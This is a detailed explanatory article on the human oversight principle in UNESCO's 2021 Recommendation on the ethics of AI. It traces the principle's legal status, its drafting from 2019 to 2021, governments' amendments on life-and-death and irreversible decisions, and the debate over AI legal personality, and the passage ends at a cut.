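# Human Oversight and Determination in the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

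## What the UNESCO Recommendation is and what legal weight it has

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) is a set of ethical standards for artificial intelligence (AI), which the member states of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization adopted in Paris on 23 November 2021. It is not a treaty, and no court can enforce it as one. It is addressed to governments and to everyone who builds, finances, sells or uses AI systems. According to UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), all 193 member states at the time adopted it. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, said that it set "the first global normative framework" for AI.

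"Human oversight and determination" is one of the Recommendation's ten principles. Its two central claims are that an AI system can never replace the ultimate responsibility and accountability of human beings, and that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. How far either claim commits a government depends first on the kind of instrument the member states adopted.

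### UNESCO and its two kinds of instrument

UNESCO is a specialized agency of the United Nations with its own members and budget, and autonomy within its fields. The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), which dates from 1945 and was reissued with later amendments, defines UNESCO's purpose as contributing to peace and security through collaboration in education, science and culture. The General Conference, where each member state has one vote, meets every two years and decides policy. An Executive Board of 58 states oversees the programme between sessions, and the Director-General heads the staff. None of these bodies can legislate for a country, and Article I of the Constitution prohibits the organisation from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction.

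UNESCO's General Conference can adopt conventions and recommendations. The 1996 edition of UNESCO's Rules of Procedure for these instruments describes conventions as texts "for ratification by Member States", so a convention binds a state only once that state has accepted it through its own constitutional process. In a recommendation, the General Conference formulates principles and norms and "invites" member states to take legislative or other steps to apply them at home. Adopting a convention requires a two-thirds majority, while a recommendation requires only a simple majority. If a draft convention wins a simple majority but falls short of two thirds, the Conference may convert it into a draft recommendation.

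The General Conference chose the weaker form for the AI text at the outset, in November 2019, when it asked the Director-General for an instrument "in the form of a recommendation". Under the Rules, it could not vote on the draft until its next ordinary session, in 2021.

States do not ratify a recommendation, so it has no list of parties. The only signatures the Rules require are those of the President of the General Conference and the Director-General, who authenticate two copies. "193 countries adopted it" therefore means that the member states made a collective decision in the General Conference, not that each government took on an obligation. A state that argued hard for the text is in the same legal position as one that took no interest in it.

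### The duty to report

UNESCO's Constitution requires each member state to submit an adopted recommendation to its "competent authorities" within one year of the close of the session. The 2021 session was due to close on 24 November, so the deadline was 24 November 2022. The Constitution does not define these authorities or require them to act on the text.

Each member state's second duty, under Article VIII of UNESCO's Constitution, is to report on the action it has taken on recommendations and conventions, at the times and in the manner the General Conference determines. Under the UNESCO Rules of 1996, initial reports are due at least two months before the first ordinary session after the one that adopted the instrument, and the Conference may then ask for additional reports by set dates. The Conference considers these reports and comments on them in one or more general reports, which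 go to the member states, the United Nations and the national commissions that link governments with UNESCO.

Read literally, that would have made the first reports on the AI text due about two months before the 2023 session. The practical timetable may well differ. The General Conference can suspend most of these articles in a particular case by a two-thirds vote, and in 2007 the Executive Board adopted a separate multi-stage procedure for instruments without their own monitoring body, as an article on CILJ, the blog of the *Cambridge International Law Journal*, explains.

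There is little doubt that the rules apply to the AI text. UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021) went to governments in March 2021 expressly under the Constitution and these Rules. But the Recommendation does not state an obligation to report to UNESCO where one would expect it, either in the three operative paragraphs, by which the General Conference adopts the text and recommends its application, or in the chapter on monitoring. According to UN News, Azoulay said on the day that UNESCO would "ask" member states to report regularly. UNESCO has used firmer language about culture. In an evaluation of its own reporting system, UNESCO (2024) described all member states as required to report on three culture recommendations, and added in the same sentence that these are not legally binding. So a state may lawfully decline to follow a recommendation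 and still have to report what it did about it.

Neither duty carries a penalty. Under the Constitution, a state loses its vote in the General Conference if its arrears exceed its dues for the current and the preceding year, and a state expelled from the United Nations automatically ceases to be a member of UNESCO, but there is no comparable sanction for a state that ignores a recommendation or fails to report on one. The CILJ article adds that the reports states do submit tend to be over-general and short of concrete measures, a criticism of the reporting system as a whole rather than of reporting on AI.

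Because the Recommendation is not legally binding, it depends on persuasion. The Right to Education Initiative, an advocacy group, says in *UNESCO instruments* that states are "politically and morally obliged" to implement UNESCO's recommendations, even though these are not binding. UNESCO's Constitution does not use that phrase, and the claim is best read as a description of how campaigners can use these texts to hold governments to standards they helped adopt. When UNESCO presented the AI text, journalists asked officials about its lack of binding force. According to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), the officials replied that member states realise the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction, which hardly answers the objection. AlgorithmWatch, a non-governmental organisation that studies automated decision-making,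 acknowledged in *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* that the document was non-binding. The group welcomed it anyway for its language on mass surveillance and the rights of affected people, which the group found missing from the European Commission's draft AI Act. Governments may have agreed to such language more readily because it would not bind them, though AlgorithmWatch did not draw that conclusion.

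### The voluntary clause

In the second operative paragraph, the General Conference recommends that member states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis". The word "voluntary" does not come from the Rules, but most of the rest of the sentence follows the standard formula. The Rules refer to "whatever legislative or other steps may be required", in conformity with each state's constitutional practice, and the Recommendation uses almost the same phrase.

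It came from Russia. As UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records, the Russian delegation proposed the addition during the 2021 negotiation in order to underscore that the document was non-binding. Several member states believed that this was already understood and implied, but they accepted the proposal by consensus. (The rapporteur gives the place as "PP26", meaning a paragraph of the preamble as then numbered. The numbered paragraph 26 of the adopted text, on proportionality, is a different passage.)

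The states that thought the words "voluntary basis" superfluous had a good case. An instrument that only "invites" action is already voluntary, and in the first negotiating session the delegations had agreed to discuss only amendments that would preserve "the effectiveness of this non-binding instrument". The clause seems to have had no legal effect, and in the negotiations it may even have worked against its purpose. When delegates turned to the following paragraph, on the role of business enterprises and other stakeholders, they agreed not to weaken the wording too much because, according to the rapporteur, the text was non-binding anyway and the previous paragraph now contained the words "voluntary basis". Russia still asked the rapporteur to record a reservation about the difficulties it might face in implementing certain parts.

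The clause also does not release a state from reporting. It makes applying the provisions voluntary, but the duty to report comes from UNESCO's Constitution, which a recommendation cannot amend.

The Recommendation uses "must" in places. Under paragraph 16, for example, everyone must respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Such sentences get their force from existing law, and paragraph 141 rules out any reading of the text that would alter states' rights or obligations under international law. A government that wants the two claims about human oversight to bind a hospital or a ministry therefore has to put them into its own legislation, a step foreseen in paragraph 9.

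### What the document contains

After a long preamble, the text runs to 141 numbered paragraphs in eight chapters. The core is a descent from the general to the particular. Four values come first: human rights and human dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles then "unpack" these values, in the drafters' word:

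1. proportionality and do no harm
2. safety and security
3. fairness and non-discrimination
4. sustainability
5. right to privacy, and data protection
6. human oversight and determination
7. transparency and explainability
8. responsibility and accountability
9. awareness and literacy
10. multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration

Eleven areas of policy action follow, with more concrete advice for member states. They run from ethical impact assessment to health and social well-being, and include data, gender, culture, education and the labour market. Provisions on human oversight also appear outside the principle devoted to it. The proportionality principle requires a final human determination in certain grave cases, and the health chapter has a rule on who decides about diagnosis and treatment. Paragraph 140 allows for such overlaps by stating that the text "needs to be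 understood as a whole". Where values or principles are in tension, paragraph 11 calls for an assessment of the particular context, within the limits of proportionality and human rights.

The chapter on monitoring makes governments mainly responsible for evaluating their own AI ethics policies, which they should do "credibly and transparently". To help them, UNESCO promised a readiness assessment, which reviews how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation, and an ethical impact assessment, which examines a single AI system. Paragraph 49 offers both to "interested Member States", a qualification that UNESCO's rapporteur notes was added in the 2021 consultations. Governments therefore need not ask UNESCO to assess their readiness. The Recommendation also suggests bodies that a state "may wish to consider", such as a national ethics commission or an observatory for AI ethics.

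### AI systems, life cycle and AI actors

The second paragraph of the UNESCO Recommendation introduces three terms that determine its scope, including AI systems. The member states declined to give a single definition of AI because it would have to change with the technology. Instead, they described AI systems as able to process data and information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", typically with aspects of reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. These systems work with varying degrees of autonomy, and their outcomes include predictions and decisions in physical and virtual environments.

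The Recommendation's description of AI systems is broad and slightly inconsistent. Its general clause refers to models and algorithms that produce a capacity to learn, but its list of methods includes scheduling, search and optimization, which need not involve learning. It also covers robots and networked devices. The delegations had argued over whether AI systems were technological or socio-technological, the latter including the people and institutions around the machine. They resolved this by deleting the word "technical" and leaving "AI systems", to cover the widest range. A government can therefore hardly exempt a tool from the human oversight principle on the grounds that it is simple or old-fashioned software, if its behaviour resembles intelligent behaviour.

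A system's life cycle runs from research, design and development through deployment and use to disassembly and termination. It includes some stages that an engineer might not think of, such as trade and financing.

An AI actor is any person or legal entity, such as a company, involved in at least one of those stages. The definition's examples include programmers, data scientists, universities, businesses and end-users. Under the two definitions together, an investor in an AI company is an AI actor, and so is a nurse who consults a triage program. Someone whom a system only assesses, such as a loan applicant, fits the definition less easily, because being subject to a decision is not obviously involvement in a stage. Since so many people count as actors, further rules are needed to determine which of them is responsible for a particular harm.

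The Recommendation treats member states both as AI actors and as the authorities that make rules for other AI actors. Companies have a weaker link to the text, since they are not members of UNESCO and have no reporting duty under Article VIII. Some have still pledged to apply it. UNESCO's press release *AI Ethics* announced that eight technology companies had signed an agreement to do so at a forum in Kranj, Slovenia. UNESCO wrote that the agreement "compels" the companies to play their role in guaranteeing human rights, which is strong wording for what the same page calls a letter of commitment.

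### Who adopted the text and who stood outside

About three hundred participants from 102 member states negotiated the text at an intergovernmental meeting in April and June 2021. Roughly ninety of the 193 countries that adopted it in November had not sent experts to that meeting. Two non-member states, the Holy See and the United States, attended as observers.

The United States left UNESCO in 2018, during Donald Trump's first presidency, and rejoined in July 2023 under Joe Biden. The exact dates come from the news aggregator Particle.news (*United States Announces Third UNESCO Withdrawal With Departure Slated for December 2026*), but the public radio station Michigan Public (2025) also puts the return about two years before July 2025. Under UNESCO's Constitution, a state that has withdrawn need only deposit a new instrument of acceptance to rejoin. The Recommendation is addressed to "Member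 States" without qualification, so the natural reading is that the United States became one of its addressees in 2023, with no separate decision on the text.

That position will probably not last. On 22 July 2025 the State Department announced a third US withdrawal from UNESCO. According to South Asian Herald (2025), the department objected to "divisive social and cultural causes", to UNESCO's emphasis on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and to the admission of Palestine as a member. None of the reported reasons concerned AI. *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) notes that administrations of both parties have opposed the Palestinian membership since 2011.

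Under Article II of the Constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the notice, so the United States remains a full member until 31 December 2026. In 1995 the General Conference voted to lengthen the notice period to 24 months, but the amendment needed acceptance by two thirds of the member states and had not entered into force when UNESCO issued the 2022 edition. After the withdrawal, the American government will no longer have to report to UNESCO on what it does about the Recommendation. American companies will still be AI actors as the text defines them, and following it will remain voluntary for them.

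## How experts first drafted the principle, 2019–2020

When the General Conference commissioned the Recommendation in November 2019, it had a preliminary study on the ethics of AI to work from, written earlier that year by the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), a body of independent experts that UNESCO set up in 1998. Between March and September 2020, a second group of experts turned COMEST's short maxims into the paragraphs on human oversight that governments later negotiated. This group called for considerably less human control than COMEST had, but insisted more firmly that some person or organisation answer for an AI system.

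### COMEST on control and responsibility

Before it took up AI, COMEST argued in a 2017 report on robotics ethics that no robot can take ethical responsibility, however advanced its capacity to learn, and that responsibility lies with the designer, manufacturer, seller, user and state. It concluded that people should "always be in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in what the robot does, and that they should have means of controlling it, such as an off switch or traceable records. The purpose of this control was to keep moral and legal responsibility with human beings. COMEST also asked whether to ban armed drones and autonomous weapons.

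The 2019 study covered AI in general and made the demand for control more absolute. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a working document for the experts who were to write the text, condenses the study into one-line principles. Under "autonomy", AI should respect human autonomy "by requiring human control at all times". Under "peace", AI "should never operate out of human control". The separate entries on responsibility and accountability are much milder. Developers and companies should consider ethics when they build autonomous systems, and there should be arrangements for attributing accountability for AI-driven decisions.

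Taken literally, control at all times would rule out much ordinary automation. A spam filter sorts messages with nobody watching, and a car's automatic emergency brake is useful because it works without the driver. Someone at UNESCO evidently saw this problem, because a note beneath the entry on autonomy, apparently the working document's own and not COMEST's, mentions the need to consider situations in which human control "could be detrimental".

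### The working document of April 2020

UNESCO's Director-General appointed the expert group, 24 independent specialists, in March 2020, and the pandemic forced them to work online. They had until the end of April to write a first text and until mid-September to revise it, with a public consultation in between. They were free to decide the content and structure, although governments would decide the final text in 2021. They started from the 10 April version of a working document, which warned that finding principles would be easier than clarifying what they meant and making them work in practice.

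In its most important remark on oversight, which is three sentences long, the working document argues that human control depends on "attribution of consequences", since situations may arise in which control at all times is not possible. The passage is brief, but it seems to reverse COMEST's 2017 argument that people should keep control so that responsibility stays human. In the working document, someone has to answer for the consequences because control may sometimes lapse. The document then asks for the "necessary and sufficient conditions" of human control, a test of when a person really has it, but none of the texts the experts wrote in 2020 contains one.

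The document was more precise about responsibility. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had distinguished four senses of the word, and the document identified two that mattered for the Recommendation: causal responsibility, where an event or agent brings about a result, and liability, where someone bears the consequences. One does not presuppose the other, so an AI system might cause a loan to be wrongly refused while a bank is liable for it. If the Recommendation did not specify which sense it meant, governments could agree on a principle of responsibility but interpret it differently.

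The experts had other models besides COMEST. UNESCO presented its principles alongside those of other organisations, several of which also tied control to responsibility. UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation, wanted machines to keep the legal status of tools, with legal persons in control of them and responsible for them at all times. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had asked for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", appropriate to the context. This is the nearest precedent in the document for the word "determination" in the title of UNESCO's principle. The Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard University, had surveyed existing sets of AI principles and found the theme of accountability in 97% of them and human control of technology in 69%. The experts could therefore expect wide agreement that somebody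 must be responsible for AI, but less agreement on how far people must control it.

### The version of May 2020

The group finished its first text in early May. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dated 15 May, has twelve principles. One is already called "Human oversight and determination" and is two paragraphs long.

Paragraph 27 begins with responsibility, as the April document had suggested. It states that it should always be possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system, from research to use, to a physical person or "an existing legal entity". The word "existing" was probably meant to rule out a new kind of legal person for machines, because under paragraph 94 governments should not give AI systems legal personality or delegate responsibility to them. Paragraph 27 adds that human oversight "refers thus" to public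 oversight as well as to oversight by individuals. The "thus" is hard to follow, but perhaps the experts reasoned that holding a company to account takes courts and regulators, which a single supervisor cannot replace.

The main departure from COMEST is in the second paragraph, number 28. It accepts that people may sometimes need to "share control" with a machine for the sake of efficacy. They may cede control only in "limited contexts", and the choice to do so remains theirs, because people should design and use AI systems to assist human decision-making and action, "never to replace ultimate human responsibility". The May text drops COMEST's phrase "at all times". It would allow a hospital to let software schedule its scans unattended, provided that a person made that choice.

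I doubt this restrains anyone much. Efficacy excludes little, since hardly anyone automates a task intending to make the results worse. The experts did not define "limited contexts" or specify which humans make the decision. It could be the nurse who works with a program every day, or a manager who signed the purchase order three years earlier and has never seen the program run. If the manager's decision counts, people can cede control once, far from any individual case, and satisfy the paragraph from then on. The wording also shifts from sharing control to ceding it. A pilot who shares control with an autopilot can still correct it, but someone who has ceded control may not be able to.

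The rest of the May text makes public oversight somewhat more concrete. Paragraph 95 would have governments require public authorities to assess their existing and proposed AI systems, including whether AI is appropriate in a given area at all. This assessment is the most natural point for an official to make the decision to cede control. It should also set up oversight mechanisms, including audits, traceability and external review. However, the April document had invited the experts to consider ethics officers who could veto projects, and the May text does not mention a veto. Under the May text, governments would only encourage companies to consider adding an "AI Ethics Officer" to oversee assessments and audits.

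The May text had no sentence on life-and-death decisions. Its principle of proportionality required an AI method to suit its aim, suit its context, and not excessively infringe the text's basic values. Software that allocated intensive-care beds would have faced the same three tests as software that recommended films. The closest the text came to a special rule was a suggestion that governments consider certifying AI systems much as they certify medical devices, in classes based partly on the expected impact on human lives.

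### The consultation of June to August 2020

UNESCO put the May text out for comment over the summer. An online consultation drew more than 800 responses. Regional and subregional meetings, also online, drew over 500 participants, and partner organisations ran workshops for about 500 more. UNESCO counted more than 50,000 comments in all, and the expert group revised the text between August and early September.

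UN agencies also sent the expert group a joint contribution. A committee approved it after a meeting in July 2020, according to *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group*, a page of UNSCEB, the board that coordinates the UN system. UNESCO led the drafting group, which included the International Labour Organization, the UN human rights office and UNICEF. Because UNESCO also provided the expert group's secretariat, the contribution was hardly an outside view.

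It is much less clear what the public wanted from human oversight. The cover page of the September text gives the totals but does not break the comments down by principle. The experts may have added the September sentence on life and death in response to the consultation, or they may have thought of it themselves, and the two texts do not show which.

### The draft of September 2020

UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), despite its name the successor to the May version, bears the date 7 September. UNESCO prepared it for written comments by the member states, ahead of the negotiation in 2021. The twelve principles had become ten. The main differences on human oversight are these:

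| | May 2020 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing responsibility | "should always be possible", from research to use | "must always be possible", for "any stage of the life cycle" |
| Public oversight | part of human oversight | part of human oversight, "as appropriate" |
| Dependence on AI | people may have to "share control" | people may have to "rely on AI systems" |
| Role of AI | people should design and use it "to assist humans" | humans "can resort to AI systems" |
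| Human responsibility | AI is "never to replace" it | AI "can never replace" it |
| Life-and-death decisions | no rule | "final human determination should apply" |

The first change tightens the text by replacing "should" with "must" and adding trade, financing, validation and termination to the life cycle. It must therefore be possible to name someone who answers for an AI system even when it is being sold or shut down. But the text now calls for public oversight only "as appropriate", which leaves governments to judge when they need to provide it.

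Replacing "share control" with "rely on" removed the confusion between sharing and ceding control, but it had a drawback. Reliance is a weaker notion than control. People rely on a calculator without giving it any authority, so the new sentence starts with something uncontroversial and then moves to ceding control. The limits on ceding control did not change. The limited contexts were still undefined, and it was still unclear who decides.

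The oversight principle changed most in its last clause. In May the experts had written a requirement about how people should research, design and use AI. A developer could violate it, for example by building a system meant to take benefit decisions with no official involved. Under the September clause, an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". Nobody can violate this by designing a product badly, but it prevents an authority from later using the excuse that the machine decided, whatever the designer intended. This closes a gap in the May wording, under which a supplier could have built a tool that was only meant to assist, officials could have approved its output without reading it, and everyone could have claimed to have followed the paragraph.

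But the principle lost its only instruction to the people who build AI systems. A company that tries to remove people from a process no longer violates paragraph 36, as long as people chose to cede control in a limited context and somebody answers for the results. The phrase "can never" may mean "must not", since the clause would be rather weak as a description (people do blame machines, and sometimes get away with it). Paragraph 68 supports this reading, because under it states should write laws that always place ultimate responsibility with natural or legal persons. Even on this reading, the clause forbids only the transfer of responsibility, and a fully automated process with a liable owner transfers none. Paragraph 68 also drops the May text's flat ban on delegating responsibility to an AI system and keeps only the rule about ultimate responsibility.

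The September draft inherited another imprecision. Under its wording, AI can never replace "human" responsibility, yet a legal entity can bear that responsibility. A company can therefore bear final "human" responsibility even if no individual in it has looked at the decision.

The rule on life and death decisions is in paragraph 26, at the end of the proportionality principle: "In scenarios that involve life and death decisions, final human determination should apply." The rest of that paragraph sets conditions for choosing an AI method at all, which the experts had just made stricter by requiring a legitimate aim and "rigorous scientific foundations". Placing the rule there makes the human decision another condition of using AI in such cases, alongside the scientific quality of the method, and no longer a matter of how an organisation supervises a system it has already chosen.

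The oversight principle permits people to cede control but does not mention the exception for life-and-death decisions. In May the principle containing that exception was next to it. By September the experts had placed four others between them, and ten paragraphs separate the exception from the permission. A ministry that consulted only the principle named "Human oversight and determination" would miss the exception unless it followed the draft's closing reminder to read the text as a whole. The draft did not yet include the sentence saying that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI.

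The experts also left the rule's terms open. A "determination" could mean that a doctor weighs the case afresh, or that she clicks "approve" on a recommendation. "Final" might include a power to stop the machine after it has started to act. The emergency brake is again a problem, because it operates in life-and-death situations where no driver could make the last decision in time, though the word "should" perhaps leaves room for such a case. Weapons are the most obvious field for a rule of this kind, and COMEST had raised them in 2017, but the draft only includes the word "weaponization" in a list of ethical issues.

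Three other passages in UNESCO's September draft apply oversight to particular institutions. Paragraph 63 mentions public bodies that would oversee the purchase of AI systems for sensitive uses such as criminal justice, welfare and health care. Paragraph 69 allows judges to use AI in their deliberations, provided the principle of human oversight is upheld. Paragraph 121, in a new chapter on health, asks states to ensure that the "final decision of diagnosis and treatment are taken by humans", while acknowledging that AI can assist. This rule is broader than paragraph 26 because it covers minor injuries as well as life-threatening conditions. It also brings back the word "assist", which had just been removed from the oversight principle.

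## What governments changed in the 2021 negotiation

By the end of June 2021, governments had reworked most of the experts' paragraphs on human oversight. They extended final human determination to decisions that are hard to undo and added a sentence against ceding life-and-death decisions to AI systems. They also kept a clause denying AI systems legal personality, although Japan wanted to leave that question open.

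### Written comments, two sessions and the weeks between

Governments had until the end of 2020 to comment in writing. Forty-eight member states, about a quarter of the membership, and two observers did so, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021). UNESCO's staff worked the comments into the text in January and February 2021 and sent the result to every member state in March. Technical and legal experts nominated by governments then negotiated it online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June. Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait chaired the meeting, and Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia was its rapporteur.

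The April session covered a very small part of the text. The delegations left several paragraphs in square brackets, which usually mark unsettled wording, and the last of these was paragraph 25. Nearly everything on human oversight comes after paragraph 25, so the delegations dealt with it mainly in the weeks between the sessions.

On 17 May UNESCO circulated the preamble and everything from paragraph 26 onwards and invited further amendments. On 31 May it circulated a working document with all the proposals. Then 130 experts from 70 countries met on 12 days over three weeks and spent more than 40 hours going through paragraphs 26 to 134. They had over 300 amendments to discuss, an average of about eight minutes each, though a few difficult paragraphs took many hours.

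The chair's rules helped by requiring each amendment to be of high importance to the country proposing it and to concern the substance of the text. Delegates were not to revive old debates or argue over style, and many withdrew proposals that found no support. The consultations could not make decisions, so the full meeting approved their results paragraph by paragraph in June. Any state could still ask to reopen an issue, and UNESCO's rapporteur describes several such attempts. Those that she attributes to a country came from Russia or Iran, and none of them concerned the paragraphs on human oversight.

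### The September and June texts compared

The meeting approved UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) on 25 June. Set beside the experts' draft of the previous September, it differs on human oversight in these places:

| | September 2020 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What an AI user has to justify (paragraph 26) | "The choice of an AI method" | "The choice to use AI systems and which AI method to use" |
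| Final human determination (paragraph 26) | for "life and death decisions" | also for decisions with an impact that is "irreversible or difficult to reverse" |
| Attributing responsibility (paragraph 35) | "It must always be possible" | "Member States should ensure that it is always possible" |
| Public oversight (paragraph 35) | "public oversight, as appropriate" | "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate" |
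| Dependence on AI (paragraph 36) | people "would have to rely" on it | people "would choose to rely" on it |
| Ceding life-and-death decisions (paragraph 36) | no rule | "As a rule", people should not do it |
| Who answers for a decision (paragraph 42) | "AI actors" | AI actors "corresponding to their role in the life cycle" |

The change with the widest effect is in paragraph 26. A final human determination should now apply to decisions whose consequences are irreversible or difficult to reverse, as well as to those that "may" involve life and death. This extends the rule well beyond hospitals and emergency services. Deporting someone or removing a child from its parents may not threaten anyone's life, but a court that later finds a mistake cannot give back the lost years.

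The new threshold depends on whether someone can undo a decision, not on how much harm it does. A wrongly refused loan may ruin a small business even though the bank could reverse the refusal the next morning. The rule covers decisions "understood" to have an impact that meets this threshold, but the delegations did not specify whose understanding counts. If it is that of the organisation using the system, the organisation in effect classifies its own decisions.

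Governments also extended paragraph 26 to the decision to use AI at all. The experts' September draft had covered only the choice of a particular AI method. Under the June text, an organisation should justify using AI by showing, among other things, that the use is proportionate to a legitimate aim and does not violate human rights. A manager who buys a system and never watches it run still satisfies the oversight principle, but should have had reasons for ceding control to it.

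The same paragraph now ends with a sentence against using AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance. This applies even when a human makes the final decision, such as an official who approves every score. The sentence begins "In particular", which makes little sense straight after the rule on human determination. It probably belongs with the earlier condition that the use of AI must not violate human rights.

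Governments added the last sentence of paragraph 36, on human oversight: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." The paragraph now includes this exception alongside the permission to cede control. The exception for decisions that are hard to reverse remains in paragraph 26, under proportionality, so an official who read only paragraph 36 could conclude that a ministry may automate deportation orders as long as somebody is accountable for them.

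Replacing "have to rely" with "choose to rely" removes an excuse. The September wording seemed to accept that people sometimes have no alternative to AI, and an understaffed hospital could have argued that this was its situation. Under the June wording, reliance is always someone's choice. But this leaves the rest of the sentence rather empty, since its point was that people keep the decision even when circumstances push them towards AI, and the June text no longer mentions such circumstances. Some people, such as a clerk whose employer has installed a risk-scoring program, also don't choose to rely on AI.

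The experts' draft of paragraph 35 required that it be possible to attribute responsibility but did not name anyone who had to ensure this. The June text gives the task to member states but weakens "must" to "should ensure". This is probably a gain, because the Recommendation works through government policy and reports, and a state can at least report on whether its law allows a victim to identify a responsible person. The delegations also extended attribution to "cases of remedy related to AI systems", a clumsy phrase that seems to mean that a person seeking redress should be able to find someone who owes it.

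The word "inclusive" before "public oversight" adds less. Elsewhere in the June text it generally refers to involving many groups in governance, so here it may mean that civil society or affected communities should take part in oversight alongside regulators. The qualifier "as appropriate" remained, so a government can still decide when public oversight is necessary.

Paragraph 42 belongs to the principle of responsibility and accountability. The experts' September draft made AI actors as a group ultimately answerable for decisions based on an AI system, without dividing responsibility among them. Under the June version, each is answerable according to their role. That should protect a nurse from blame for a flaw in a program's design, but it also lets everyone argue that someone else had the decisive role.

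### Changes outside the main paragraphs

Some of the more practical changes to human oversight are in paragraphs on other subjects. In paragraph 38, on transparency, the experts had given people a "right to be aware" when an algorithm informs a decision about them, and a chance to ask for an explanation. The delegations removed the language of rights because some states preferred to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under the June text, people should instead be able to learn the reasons for a decision affecting their rights and freedoms, and to put their case to a designated member of staff who is "able to review and correct the decision". This is an unusually concrete form of human oversight, although it happens after the decision and only if the affected person starts it.

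The June text also treats the courts differently. In the September draft, independent judiciary systems seem to be among the mechanisms that would oversee AI. Paragraph 62 of the June text instead lists the judiciary with law enforcement, welfare and health care as sensitive users whose AI systems oversight authorities should monitor. Paragraph 63 keeps the experts' rule that human oversight applies when judges use AI in their deliberations. It adds that such use needs "sufficient safeguards" for fundamental rights, the rule of law and judicial independence, and it repeats the principle of human oversight.

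Governments removed almost every reference to weapons. In paragraph 2's list of ethical issues, they replaced "weaponization" with "security and policing, dual use", and they added a phrase to paragraph 1 that limits the whole text to ethical issues "within UNESCO's mandate". During the consultations, a few states wanted more references to peace, security and stability, but the others rejected this on the grounds that the text already covered them sufficiently. In the same months, governments adopted a rule against ceding life-and-death decisions to AI systems and removed the text's plainest reference to the machines most likely to make them. The rapporteur does not explain the removal, but the most likely reason is that military matters fall outside UNESCO's field.

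### Who proposed the changes

It is not known who proposed the changes to paragraphs 26, 35 and 36. UNESCO's rapporteur attributes many other positions to countries, such as Singapore's worry about sharing source code and the objection by Poland and Morocco to the phrase "constitutional practice", but she does not discuss these three paragraphs individually. The working document of 31 May (SHS/IGM-AIETHICS/2021/INT-JUN/1) contained the proposed amendments and may well show which state proposed each one.

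No state seems to have asked for a reservation on the life-and-death rule or on its extension to decisions that are hard to reverse. This is some evidence of agreement, because states used the rapporteur's report to put their dissent on record, often on small points. Russia and Iran did so repeatedly, and the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan did so as well. *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence* (Natorski, 2024) describes intense negotiations over every detail and numerous controversies among the member states. Agreement on the rule may have been easy because the text was voluntary. Delegations also gave its voluntary status as a reason not to dilute the text. For example, when Russia and Iran wanted a reference to domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data, a large majority refused.

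### The debate on legal personality

Governments kept the clause in paragraph 68 that AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves", which was already in the experts' draft. A legal person is an entity, such as a company, that can hold rights and duties under the law and can typically own property and be sued. UNESCO's rapporteur reports a strong consensus to keep the clause because it upholds the principle of human oversight and determination. This is the only decision in her report that the delegations tie to that principle by name.

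The clause against giving AI systems legal personality helps keep people and organizations responsible for what those systems do, although an official could supervise a machine closely without it. Paragraph 68 requires that ultimate responsibility always lie with "natural or legal persons", and if a parliament made an AI system a legal person, the system itself would meet that condition. The company running a benefits program could then claim that the program was liable for its own errors, and a family that had lost its income might win a judgment against a defendant with no money.

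Japan, which had helped pay for the June session, said it was important to keep discussions of legal personality open. It argued that there was no international consensus on such issues and that they might become relevant in the future. The rapporteur does not record Japan as defending legal personality itself. The lack of consensus was a weak argument, because the meeting was meant to create consensus and the delegations had nearly reached it on this clause.

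A better argument for Japan's position is that giving an AI system legal personality need not release anyone from liability. Companies are legal persons, and legislatures still make directors liable for some of what companies do. A future law might give an AI system a limited legal status, perhaps with compulsory insurance to ensure that victims are paid, and keep its operator liable too. Such a law would conflict with paragraph 68 even though a human being or a company remained responsible. The delegations may have thought the risk of abuse outweighed the possible benefit, or they may have seen no use for the idea in 2021.

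Under paragraph 68, member states should "take into account" that AI systems should not have legal personality, but they are not prohibited from granting it. A state that tried some form of it would be departing from a voluntary text, and Japan was able to let the clause pass with a comment on the record.

The delegations made two smaller changes to the same paragraph. States should now introduce liability frameworks only "where necessary", which is reasonable, since existing law may already cover the case. The June text also refers to the "functioning" of AI systems where the experts had written "behaviour", as it does in the paragraphs on explainability and monitoring. Perhaps the delegates wanted to avoid making a program sound like an agent, which would fit with refusing it legal personality, but the rapporteur does not mention the change.

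### Global Partners Digital on the threshold

The most direct criticism of the oversight rules came from outside the meeting, from Global Partners Digital (GPD), an organisation that works on human rights in digital policy. GPD published *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) on 30 April, the last day of the first session. It mainly objected to UNESCO taking an "ethical" approach at all. GPD argued that international human rights law already covers most of the harm that AI can do to people, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and that governments could use undefined ethical values to avoid their obligations under that law.

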